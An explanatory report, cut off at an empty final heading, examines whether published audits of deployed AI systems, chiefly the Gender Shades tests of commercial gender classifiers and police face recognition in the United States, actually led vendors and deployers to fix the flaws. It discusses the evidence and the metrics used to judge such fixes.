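# Do published flaw findings in deployed AI systems lead to fixes?

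## Flaw findings, fixes and how to tell whether one led to the other

A flaw finding is published evidence that an AI system in use performs worse than its maker claims, fails for some group, or relies on the wrong signal. The best-documented findings concern commercial software that classifies faces by gender, face-search tools used by American and British police, Epic's hospital alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), an algorithm that picked patients for extra care, software that reads medical images, and COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

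Publishing a flaw finding does not oblige anyone to act on it. Many findings come from audits, which are independent tests of a system against stated expectations. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code and conduct* (2024) warns that developers do not necessarily reduce the harm, remove the product or compensate anyone after an audit. Even a law that requires audits may not require fixes. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) points out that New York City makes employers publish bias audits of their automated hiring tools but does not make them correct the problems the audits reveal.

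An improvement that follows a published finding may have another cause, since vendors often retrain, replace and retire their models for reasons of cost and competition. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) gives an example. In September 2025, Facchini had four language models decide whether to invest in a startup, keeping the pitch fixed and varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old identifier. With byte-for-byte identical prompts, its preference for founders from elite universities was about four fifths of its earlier size. Facchini thinks OpenAI had changed how it serves the model, though the exact mechanism remains unknown. Someone who saw only the two measurements might instead credit the first audit with a partial fix.

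### Who can change what

The vendor, which builds and supplies the system, can retrain the model, add training data, change the default settings or stop selling the product. The deployer is the hospital, police force, court or agency that uses the system. Deployers usually cannot change the model, but they decide whom to score, how high a score must be before staff see an alert, what staff do next, and whether to keep the system. Sometimes one organisation is both vendor and deployer, as when a government builds its own risk score.

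The European Union's AI Act divides the roles in much the same way. It calls the vendor a "provider", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The division matters because the organisation that answers for a decision may have no control over the software behind it. For example, a fund that bought Facchini's GPT-4.1 screening tool would have ended up with a different tool that year without changing anything itself.

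A regulator is a public authority with legal power over vendors, deployers or both. It can issue guidance, demand tests, impose fines or forbid a use. Xiao and colleagues mention two examples. The US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, and Sweden's privacy authority fined the national police for using the face-search service Clearview AI without proper authorisation. Both penalties applied to the organisation that used the software, and neither required anyone to make the software more accurate.

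### The kinds of response

In a *product change*, the vendor alters or replaces the system. In a *use change*, the deployer keeps the system but uses it differently, for instance with another threshold, fewer alerts or a new policy on who must check the output. In a *withdrawal*, the vendor stops selling the system or the deployer stops using it. In the AI Act, "withdrawal" means keeping a system from reaching the market, and "recall" means taking it back from deployers or disabling it. Here "withdrawal" covers both. A *rule change* is a law, regulation, court ruling or piece of official guidance that responds to the finding.

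Vendors can also *dispute* a finding. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) sorts the reported responses to thousands of AI incidents and puts avoidance and denial in a separate category, on the grounds that denial protects a reputation and leaves the hazard in place. That fairly describes many corporate statements. It fits disputes over statistical findings less well, since a vendor may have a real point about the sample or the settings, and such a dispute deserves an answer on the merits.

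The remaining possibility is *no response on record*. Xiao and colleagues examined 1,060 incidents in a public repository and found a statement from the responsible party in 51% of them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that only 5.8% of new incidents in another collection, the AI Incident Database, have a response. These figures aren't directly comparable because they count different things. The AI Incident Database counts only official responses that its editors have tagged and that at least acknowledge the incident directly, whereas Xiao and colleagues counted any public statement, including denials. A blank entry may therefore mean that the vendor did nothing, that it fixed the flaw quietly, or that it replied but nobody recorded the reply.

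Incidents lead to comment much more often than to action. In Xiao and colleagues' data, 11% of incidents led to a change in the system's design, 7% to a change in law or policy, and 4% to the end of a product or feature. These figures are only a rough guide to flaw findings, because the repository also includes deepfake scams, copyright disputes and much else, and a language model did the sorting. The model agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions they checked.

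The AI Act will make some of these responses mandatory. Under *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system violates the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A published finding could give the provider that reason. The duty applies from December 2027 for some high-risk systems and from August 2028 for others.

### What would count as evidence of a fix

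The *Magenta Book*, the British government's guide to evaluation, describes an impact evaluation as a test of what changed, by how much, and how far the change was due to the intervention. For a flaw finding, this means asking whether the flaw shrank and whether the finding is the reason. Evidence that answers one of these questions may be useless for the other.

To show that a flaw has shrunk, someone must measure the system again on the same or equivalent data, with the same settings and the same definition of an error, and record the date and version. Small departures from these conditions can spoil the comparison. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated audits of TikTok's video recommendations, one of them more than three and a half years after the original. The earlier researchers had found that following an account influenced the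 feed most, while the new runs found that watching a video did. But the choice of metric alone could produce completely different findings, and the videos on the platform had changed along with the algorithm. Mosnar and colleagues also ran some of their tests twice within a short period to see how much the results varied by chance, since chance variation can otherwise be mistaken for a fix.

A re-test can also be too similar to the original, because a vendor that knows the test can prepare for it. *Saving Face* (2020), a study of audits of facial recognition, found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, a task on which outsiders had already publicly tested both. The strongest evidence of a fix therefore includes a repeat of the original test, followed by a test on fresh data or a related task.

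None of this shows why the system improved. That requires an estimate of what would have happened without the finding, and the most practical way to get one is to compare the system with similar ones that the finding did not name. If a named system's error rate falls from 30% to 10% over a year in which an unnamed rival's falls from 30% to 25%, the industry as a whole may have improved by 5 points, which leaves 15 for something particular to the named vendor. This comparison works only if researchers tested the rival at both dates. It can also understate the finding's effect if the rival's vendor read about the finding and hurried its own repairs, or overstate it if the named vendor had more money and better engineers.

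A dated statement by the vendor helps to show that a finding led to a fix, especially if it identifies the finding, the version and what the engineers changed. Some researchers tell the vendor first and publish after a fixed period (coordinated disclosure), which also establishes when the vendor learned of the flaw. Dates can rule out a cause more firmly than they can establish one. An update released before the vendor heard of the finding cannot be a response to it, but an update released a week later may have been in preparation for months. Vendors also have motives to present a planned upgrade as a prompt response, or to avoid admitting that a critic was right.

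Withdrawals are especially hard to attribute to a single cause. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 systems that critics wanted withdrawn, 24 of which organisations had abandoned. One was an Arkansas algorithm that cut home-care hours for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for low-income Americans. The state gave it up after three years, during which recipients campaigned, lawyers sued, journalists covered it and a state court invalidated it. The ruling is the obvious immediate cause, but it probably would not have come without the campaign, the legal action and the reporting. Johnson and colleagues also suspect that organisations had motives missing from public sources, such as shareholder pressure.

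A press release is much weaker evidence because it may announce a plan that nobody carries out. Popchanovska and colleagues likewise caution that a reported response anywhere in their collection does not establish that the action happened or that it worked. A formal audit can also mislead. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which examines audits of DNA-analysis software, uses "audit washing" to mean a poor audit that lends credibility to an inadequate system.

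The settings of a vendor's own test are worth checking closely, because they can lower the reported error rate without any change to the software. Suppose outside researchers test a face classifier on 100 photographs and find 20 errors. The vendor then counts only the 60 photographs on which the same software was most confident, finds 3 errors, and accurately reports an error rate of 5%.

Even careful writers sometimes assume that a published finding caused a fix because the fix came later. *Can AI be Auditable? (2025)* recounts the best-known audit of commercial face analysis and concludes that outside scrutiny "led to fairer AI systems". That may well be true, but supporting the claim requires a re-test and a comparison.

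### False alarms, missed cases and the threshold

Most flaw findings are about error rates, which can vary widely for the same system depending on how its deployer sets it up. In an invented example, a hospital's screening tool gives each of 1,000 people a score from 0 to 100, and 100 of them have the condition it looks for. The tool raises an alert for any score at or above a threshold, which the hospital sets first at 40 and then at 70.

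| | Threshold 40 | Threshold 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 260 | 95 |
| People with the condition, flagged | 80 | 50 |
| People with the condition, missed | 20 | 50 |
| People without the condition, flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Sensitivity | 80 / 100 = 80% | 50 / 100 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 180 / 900 = 20% | 45 / 900 = 5% |
| Positive predictive value | 80 / 260 = 31% | 50 / 95 = 53% |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags. The false positive rate is the share of people *without* the condition whom it flags. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right. The last two are easy to confuse. At a threshold of 40, the false positive rate is only 20%, yet 69% of the alerts are false because healthy people outnumber the sick by nine to one.

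Raising the threshold cuts false alarms from 180 to 45 but increases missed cases from 20 to 50. A nurse overwhelmed by alerts would notice the improvement at once, while the 30 additional missed patients might go unnoticed.

Real systems show the same trade-off, sometimes in extreme form. *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records* examines a model that predicts which hospital patients will fall. At a threshold of 0.50, about 81% of the model's alerts were correct, but it caught only about 16% of the patients who fell. At 0.08, it caught 67% of them, but only 16% of its alerts were correct.

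A better figure after a finding need not mean a better model. If a deployer responds to complaints about false alarms by raising the threshold, only the use of the model has changed, but a re-test that reports only false alarms will make this look like a repair. A flaw attributed to a model can also come from its settings. *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis* traces its model's missed narrowings of the heart's arteries to the chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raised sensitivity from 39–62%, depending on the artery segment, to 83–90%, but produced many more false flags.

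Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is, as *Using Bayes' Rule to Define the Value of Evidence from Syndromic Surveillance* explains for disease outbreaks. If the invented tool were used at a threshold of 40 in a clinic where only 10 people in 1,000 have the condition, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, it would flag 8 of those 10 and 198 of the other 990. Only 4% of its alerts would be right, instead of 31%. Two hospitals can therefore report very different predictive values for the same software without either having made a mistake.

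### AUC and calibration

Researchers who want a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold often report the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is also the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. The invented tool would have an AUC of roughly 0.83.

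Changing the threshold doesn't change the AUC, so the AUC is useful for telling whether the model changed or only the setting did. But it is a poor guide to how the tool performs in daily use, where staff work with one threshold. *Non-Invasive Prediction of Metabolic Syndrome Using Explainable Machine Learning* describes a model with an AUC of about 0.70 but very low sensitivity at a threshold of 0.50. The model ranked people moderately well, but few of those with the condition scored high enough to trigger an alert.

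Calibration measures how closely a tool's scores match actual risk. Among people to whom a well-calibrated tool assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in every 100 turn out to have the condition. A tool can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If every score from a well-calibrated tool were halved, the order of the patients and the AUC would stay the same, but a patient scored at 20% would have a real risk of 40%. A vendor can often fix this by rescaling the scores, without retraining the model. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. A tool that gave each of the 1,000 people in the example a 10% risk would be perfectly calibrated for that population, but its AUC would be 0.5.

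## Gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++

The best-known audit of commercial face analysis began in 2016 as Joy Buolamwini's master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Face-detection software had failed to find her face until she put on a white mask. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how well three commercial products guess a person's gender from a photograph. All three did worst on women with darker skin. Fifteen months after the first test, researchers tested newer versions of the products and two rivals on the same photographs. The retest provides good evidence on whether the flaw shrank and some evidence on why.

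### The 2017 test

A gender classifier takes a photograph of a face and returns "male" or "female". Microsoft, IBM and others sold theirs through APIs, which let outside developers build the classifiers into their own applications. Any bias in a classifier also affects the users of those applications.

Existing photo collections were poorly suited to comparing accuracy across skin types. In IJB-A, a US government collection, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. A product could misclassify all of those women and still be more than 95% accurate overall.

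Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and populations at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark, or about 270 people.

Three annotators, including both authors, labelled each portrait for gender and skin type, and a dermatologist supplied the definitive skin-type labels. The skin-type labels use the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and cover a wide range of skin tones. The gender labels were based on names, titles and appearance, so they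 reflect how others perceive a person. Like the classifiers, they allow only two categories.

The products were Microsoft's Face API, IBM's Watson Visual Recognition and Face++, made by the Chinese company Megvii. Buolamwini and Gebru tested them in April and May 2017. The table gives the share of each group that each product misclassified.

| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
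|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the benchmark but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. MIT News reported that two of the products were wrong 46.5% and 46.8% of the time for women with the darkest skin type, barely better than chance. A customer who saw only the first column might have missed this disparity and thought all three products fit for general use.

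Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs explained the result, because the African portraits varied more in pose and generally had lower resolution than the European ones. They looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and good resolution and included many people from both skin groups. The error rates on darker-skinned women were still 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. Microsoft's product made no other errors on these portraits.

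Image quality is therefore not the main cause, and skin colour itself may not be either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may correlate with facial shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data. If so, a vendor that only corrected for underexposed photographs would have fixed few of the errors.

### Disclosure, new versions and the re-test

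On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the paper to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii with the company names removed. The *New York Times* reported the results, with names, on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented them at a conference on 24 February. Notifying the companies before making the results public resembles the coordinated disclosure that security researchers use for software vulnerabilities. IBM used the time to send back results from an updated model, which Buolamwini published alongside her own.

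IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. Counted from the December message, those releases fall on 23 February, 26 June and 27 June 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two products that *Gender Shades* had not named, Amazon's Rekognition and the classifier of Kairos, a small face-recognition company. In the next table, "gap" means the difference in percentage points between a product's error rates on its worst and best groups.

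| Product | Error on darker women, May 2017 | Error on darker women, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 31.37 |

Microsoft went from misclassifying about 56 of the darker-skinned women to about 4, Face++ from about 93 to 11, and IBM from about 94 to 46. Overall error also fell, by 5.7 percentage points for Microsoft, 8.3 for Face++ and 7.7 for IBM, so the improvement for darker-skinned women did not come with lower overall accuracy.

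Every product still performed worst on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's remaining gap was so small that a few photographs could change it, whereas IBM had removed only about half of the original flaw. Buolamwini warned a US House of Representatives committee in 2019 that even a gap of a few points affects a great many people when companies apply the software to hundreds of millions of faces (*Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*).

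The re-test left out any face that the software failed to detect, so a new version that missed more of the difficult faces would look more accurate than it was. But the photos were posed official portraits, so this probably explains little of a 20- or 30-point drop in the error rate.

### Whether the audit caused the improvement

Raji and Buolamwini conclude that the audit pushed the companies it named to act. They support this by comparing those companies with Amazon and Kairos, which the audit did not name. In August 2018, Amazon's and Kairos's products performed much as the named companies' products had in May 2017.

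The comparison is weakened because nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's classifiers in 2017. Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women might have already fallen from 50% by the time it was measured, which would be an improvement about as large as Microsoft's. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they cannot tell how fast the two companies' classifiers were improving.

Kairos is also an odd comparison. Raji and Buolamwini included it because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, so the company clearly knew about the finding even though *Gender Shades* did not name it. The difference between named and unnamed vendors was not always large. IBM's error rate on darker-skinned women was only 5.5 percentage points lower than that of Kairos.

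Error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by no more than 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men. This difference could reflect a repair aimed at the published flaw, but any better model, built for any reason, would have improved most where the old one made the most errors, and the products had made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men.

The vendors' own statements are better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, and stressed the role of training data. Megvii, which makes Face++, said very little, at least in English-language sources, so the case that *Gender Shades* prompted its update rests mostly on timing. The new version of Face++ appeared a day after Microsoft's, too soon to have been a response to it.

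IBM may well have started work on its new model before it received the paper. In February 2018, two months after IBM received it, Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson, told MIT News that the model was already out. That is a short time to gather photographs, then train, test and release a commercial model. The audit could still have influenced how IBM tested and presented the model. Microsoft is the most convincing of the three cases that the audit led to a fix, because it took six months and cited the study.

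Some of the improvement may also be specific to these 1,270 portraits, a possibility Raji and Buolamwini raise. They state that nobody had shared the benchmark publicly or with any company between the two tests, although the first page of *Gender Shades* invites readers to download it. A company could also have rebuilt the benchmark from parliamentary websites, and IBM did test its new model on a replica. The World Economic Forum's *AI facial recognition works better for white skin* (2018) quotes Puri calling the model more balanced "across the benchmark that Joy was looking at".

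Engineers can tune a product to a test without cheating. If they have several candidate models and release the one that does best on official portraits, the published score will probably overstate its accuracy. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reported small gaps in gender classification, which fit this explanation, though the other tasks in that study may just be harder.

Matching a person to a police photograph is a separate task from classifying gender, so a better gender classifier doesn't show whether a vendor's software will match the wrong person. US government tests of face matching in 2019 found large racial differences in false matches.

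### Why IBM reported a much lower error rate

IBM reported a 3.46% error rate for its new model on darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini's re-test found 16.97%. IBM counted only answers with more than 99% confidence, whereas the re-test followed the rule in *Gender Shades* and accepted whichever label scored higher, regardless of confidence.

A cut-off like this affects some groups more than others. In the 2017 test, only IBM's product supplied confidence scores, which Buolamwini and Gebru plotted by group. Scores for lighter-skinned people were close to 1, while those for darker-skinned women went as low as about 0.75. If the new model behaved similarly, a 99% threshold would have excluded few lighter-skinned people but many darker-skinned women, including those the software was most likely to misclassify.

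IBM's figure could be right for an application that discards every uncertain answer. A developer who accepts every label would get an error rate closer to 17%. A customer can't judge the lower figure without also knowing how many darker-skinned women received no usable answer.

According to The Mercury News' *Less biased facial recognition?* (2018), IBM said that it had cut the error rate of its facial analysis nearly tenfold. This claim may rest on the same mismatch, since dividing the 34.7% in *Gender Shades* by IBM's 3.46% gives almost exactly ten. If so, IBM compared all answers from the old model with only the most confident answers from the new one. Under the same rule for both versions, the error rate on darker-skinned women roughly halved, and the overall error rate fell from 12.1% to about 4.4%.

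### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the re-test as soon as the press reported it in January 2019. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, made the company's case in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

Wood objected that the researchers had tested the wrong feature. Rekognition offers facial analysis, which predicts attributes such as gender or the presence of glasses, and facial recognition, which matches one face with another. The re-test covered only facial analysis, yet the paper described exposing weaknesses in "facial recognition products". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made the same complaint about press coverage in its *Note to Press* (2019).

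They are right that errors in gender classification do not measure false matches. Buolamwini replied that every system that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias, and that police can use a guessed gender to narrow a search, according to the summary in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. This is a good reason to take the result seriously, but not as a test of face matching.

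Amazon's complaint about thresholds is less persuasive. Wood wrote that the paper did not include the confidence levels it used, and that results were very different at the recommended level. But *Gender Shades* had already published the rule for choosing a label. Amazon later claimed that MIT refused to release its testing parameters. *About-Face*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), calls that claim false because the method had by then been public for about a year.

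Wood recommended the 99% threshold for police who use face matching, not for developers who classify gender. But the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition, told a reporter, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold". POGO also found that Amazon's advice had changed from an example at 85% to a recommendation of 95% and then 99%. Buolamwini added that software can be highly confident and still wrong, and that users often keep the default settings.

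Wood's point about versions is stronger. Amazon had updated Rekognition in November 2018, after the August re-test but before the results came out, so the published error rates described a version Amazon had since replaced. Buolamwini answered that some customers keep using old versions, and asked how many had adopted the new one. Her figures remain valid for August 2018, but they don't show how well Rekognition worked in January 2019.

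Amazon ran its own test of the new version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in gender classification accuracy between the groups. Wood gave no error rates and did not say where the photographs came from. Buolamwini objected that nobody could judge the result without details of the dataset.

Another problem with Amazon's test is that it sorted people by ethnicity. A category such as "African American" covers many skin tones, and the worst errors in 2017 were on women with the darkest skin. Amazon's result and the re-test could both be correct, since the tests used different versions and faces, and possibly different thresholds.

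Amazon could have settled the matter by running the November version on the parliamentary portraits and counting gender errors by the original rule. Instead, it used photographs from parliamentary websites to test face matching. It compared them with a million other faces and reported no false matches at the 99% threshold, but this test did not measure gender classification, the task in dispute.

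Many specialists sided with the researchers. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* reported that about 45 researchers had signed an open letter urging Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, and POGO later counted 73 signatories. The signatories accused Amazon of misrepresenting the study's technical details. Their letter strengthens the case that the August test was sound, but it could not show how the November version performed.

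### The photographs needed for a repair

IBM set out to supply the whole field with more varied training data. In June 2018, The Mercury News reported, it promised one dataset of more than a million images and another of 36,000 balanced by ethnicity, gender and age. It released the larger one, Diversity in Faces, in early 2019. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019) reports that IBM said its relationship with Buolamwini had informed the work. The release came after the August 2018 re-test, so it does not explain the improvement in IBM's product.

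Researchers needed better data. Buolamwini's testimony reproduces figures from IBM's report on seven prominent face datasets. In six of them, people with darker skin made up less than 19%, including AgeDB, at 5.4%.

But IBM took the photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, relying on Creative Commons licences that allow reuse. The uploader chooses a photograph's licence and may not be the person in it. Even people who uploaded pictures of themselves had no reason to expect that a company would put their faces in a facial recognition dataset.

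Raji, Gebru and colleagues warn that a well-intentioned audit can harm the people it is supposed to protect, and Diversity in Faces is an example. An audit that reveals a shortage of dark-skinned faces in the data gives companies a reason to collect more of them, with or without permission. The people in those images may then be subject to more accurate surveillance, which many of them never wanted. Buolamwini also told Congress that more inclusive data might not remove the differences in accuracy, since the improved products were still least accurate on women of colour.

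Buolamwini and Gebru chose politicians for the audit's benchmark partly because they were public figures whose portraits carried permissive licences. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer provides the portraits because the European Union's data protection law now covers many of them, according to its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. It planned to release the products' original answers instead, which would let other researchers check the 2017 calculations but not test a new product on the same faces.

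### The retirement of gender inference

Microsoft eventually withdrew the feature it had repaired. The Algorithmic Justice League reports that the company announced it would retire face-based gender classification in 2023. Microsoft said it would not support a general-purpose system that "purports to infer emotional states, gender, age" and several other attributes, including smiles, hair and makeup.

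*Gender Shades* may have contributed to that decision, but it probably doesn't fully explain it. Microsoft had already closed nearly all of the gap on the benchmark by August 2018, and the study had not examined emotion, age or makeup. The breadth of the list and the word "purports" suggest a broader doubt about drawing such conclusions from faces.

IBM had gone further in June 2020, when it shut down its product and left the facial recognition market. Microsoft and Amazon announced limits on sales to police the same month. Nobody can now re-test IBM's classifier or Microsoft's retired feature as customers once used them. To test whether a current version of Face++ still has the flaw, researchers would have to collect the old portraits again or assemble and label new ones. Results from new portraits would not be strictly comparable with those from 2017 and 2018.

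## Police face recognition in the United States

Police use face recognition to identify people in photographs, often frames from security cameras, and a mistake can send an innocent person to jail.

### Why a search can implicate the wrong person

One-to-one verification checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. A one-to-many search compares one photograph with every face in a collection, called the gallery, and returns the closest matches. A false positive in verification might let a stranger into someone's phone, while a false positive in a police search gives detectives the name of someone who had nothing to do with the crime.

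A search also creates far more opportunities for error. Suppose a program wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of strangers. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone would almost certainly fail, but a search of 1.6 million photographs at the same setting would produce about 16 false matches. If the error rate were ten times higher for pairs of Black women, a search for one Black woman would wrongly match about ten of every 100,000 other Black women in the gallery, instead of one.

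A stricter threshold reduces these errors only if the police use one, and the sheriff's office in Washington County did not. Without a threshold, the software returns the closest faces even if the resemblance is weak.

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) searches a gallery of arrest and parole photographs, according to its published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026). If the culprit isn't in the gallery, every candidate the software returns is innocent, even if it ranks faces perfectly. Black Americans are overrepresented in arrest records, so they would face more of these false leads even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

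A human check may not catch a false match, because the software has picked someone who looks like the suspect. An eyewitness may choose that person from a photo line-up for the same reason. Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as a phone record or an alibi, is a much better test of the match.

### The 2019 government tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) examined 189 of them for differences between demographic groups. In one-to-one matching, false positives were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

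NIST tested one-to-many searches separately, using 1.6 million mugshots from an FBI database. False positive rates were higher for African American women, which NIST considered particularly important because false positives could lead to false accusations. According to Price's (2019) summary, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, some algorithms did not have this problem, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate. A police department could therefore reduce the disparity by switching to a more equitable algorithm instead of waiting for its vendor to fix the current one.

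The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, replied that only four of 116 algorithms tested on US mugshots had false match rates above 1% for any demographic group. A large disparity between groups can indeed involve few errors in verification, as when an algorithm wrongly matches one in a million pairs from one group and one in 100,000 from another. But a 1% rate is far too high for a search. If the software wrongly matched 1% of strangers, one search of 1.6 million mugshots would produce about 16,000 false matches. No police department could work with that many, so the 1% figure is a poor guide to how often real searches go wrong.

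US Customs and Border Protection also defended its use of face recognition after the NIST study, citing the steps it takes to make identifications more reliable (HSToday, *CBP Defends Facial Recognition Use After NIST Report Finds Bias in Technology*). Border checks are usually easier than criminal searches because travellers face a camera at close range and officers can compare them with a passport photograph or a short list of expected passengers.

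NIST has continued to test new algorithms, so vendors have a public ranking to compete on and buyers can compare products under the same conditions. The ranking doesn't cover everything that matters in a police search, because a department may run an older version of an algorithm, search a different gallery or start from a much worse photograph.

In November 2023 the NYPD revised its policy's section on unequal effects to reflect what it called "major improvements" in the technology's accuracy. That may be a fair description of the best algorithms, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the NYPD's own searches. Amnesty International, which analysed more than 2,700 NYPD documents with the campaign group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), found that the department had stopped tracking the technology's accuracy in 2015 after concluding that the error rate was too high. Without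 that record, the department has no baseline for showing that its results have improved.

### The sales halts of June 2020

Three large vendors changed their policies within four days in June 2020. On 8 June, IBM told members of Congress it was leaving the general facial recognition market. On 10 June, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition. On 11 June, Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until a federal law governed its use. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021.

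The immediate cause was almost certainly the protests over the police murder of George Floyd on 25 May 2020. *Gender Shades* had been public for more than two years by then, and the NIST study for six months. Amazon had spent much of 2019 disputing the research and defending its sales to police. IBM announced its exit in a letter about racial justice and police reform.

The research alone had not persuaded Amazon to stop, but it did influence the decisions. IBM called for bias testing of AI used in law enforcement in its letter, and the earlier campaign against Rekognition had given protesters a specific product to object to.

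The first widely reported wrongful arrest from a face match cannot explain the halts, because the press did not report it until 24 June, after the halts. The companies also did not tie their decisions to a particular error rate. Microsoft made resuming sales conditional on action by Congress, so a more accurate algorithm would not have met its condition.

Police could also buy from other companies. Clearview AI, which searches photographs collected from the internet, was already popular with some officers. Biometric Update's *NYPD's new facial recognition policy sparks immediate calls for a ban* reported that the NYPD had run 11,000 Clearview searches. A department spokeswoman said "to not use technology like this would be negligent".

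Police could still buy face searches after the halts of 2020, although the sellers changed. Clearview was still selling to the federal government in 2026. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, describes records from the Bureau of Indian Affairs, which investigates crimes on tribal land. The bureau sought six Clearview accounts for missing-person investigations through a sole-source notice, meaning that it planned to buy from one supplier without a competition. The records show that it was already using Clearview months earlier.

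### Wrongful arrests and the change in Detroit

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he did not commit, after software matched his driving licence photograph to a grainy surveillance image. Although his case became public that June, Detroit police made a similar mistake in February 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with.

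Three people sued Detroit over misidentifications, and the city settled with Robert Williams in 2024. Detroit police used face recognition only nine times in 2025, 91% less often than in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. That implies about 100 searches in 2023. Three of the nine searches concerned murders.

This is a substantial drop in use, and Biometric Update credits the lawsuits with forcing the department to revisit its policies. The timing supports that account, as does a rough comparison with New York. Press reports put the number of searches there at about 26,000 in 2025. New York has around 13 times as many people as Detroit but ran nearly 3,000 times as many searches, so Detroit's decline was not simply part of a national retreat from the technology.

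Fewer searches mean fewer chances to accuse the wrong person, but they don't show that each search has become safer. With only nine searches in a year, even a serious error rate might produce no wrongful arrests. A better test would be whether detectives had independent evidence before each arrest that followed a match.

Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, discusses a Washington Post investigation which found that officers elsewhere routinely ignored their own rules and arrested the software's top match without investigating first. Guariglia works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that wants police use banned even if the software is accurate. The investigation supports the narrower point that telling police to treat a match only as a lead does little if nobody enforces it.

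Nobody knows how many wrongful arrests have involved face recognition. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, counts at least seven confirmed misidentifications, six of them involving Black people, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026). The Legal Aid Society, New York City's largest group of public defenders, has seen seven such arrests in its own work over the past five years. The two counts may overlap or use different definitions. Both are probably too low, because a defendant may never learn that a face search started the investigation.

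### Bans, exceptions and a federal penalty

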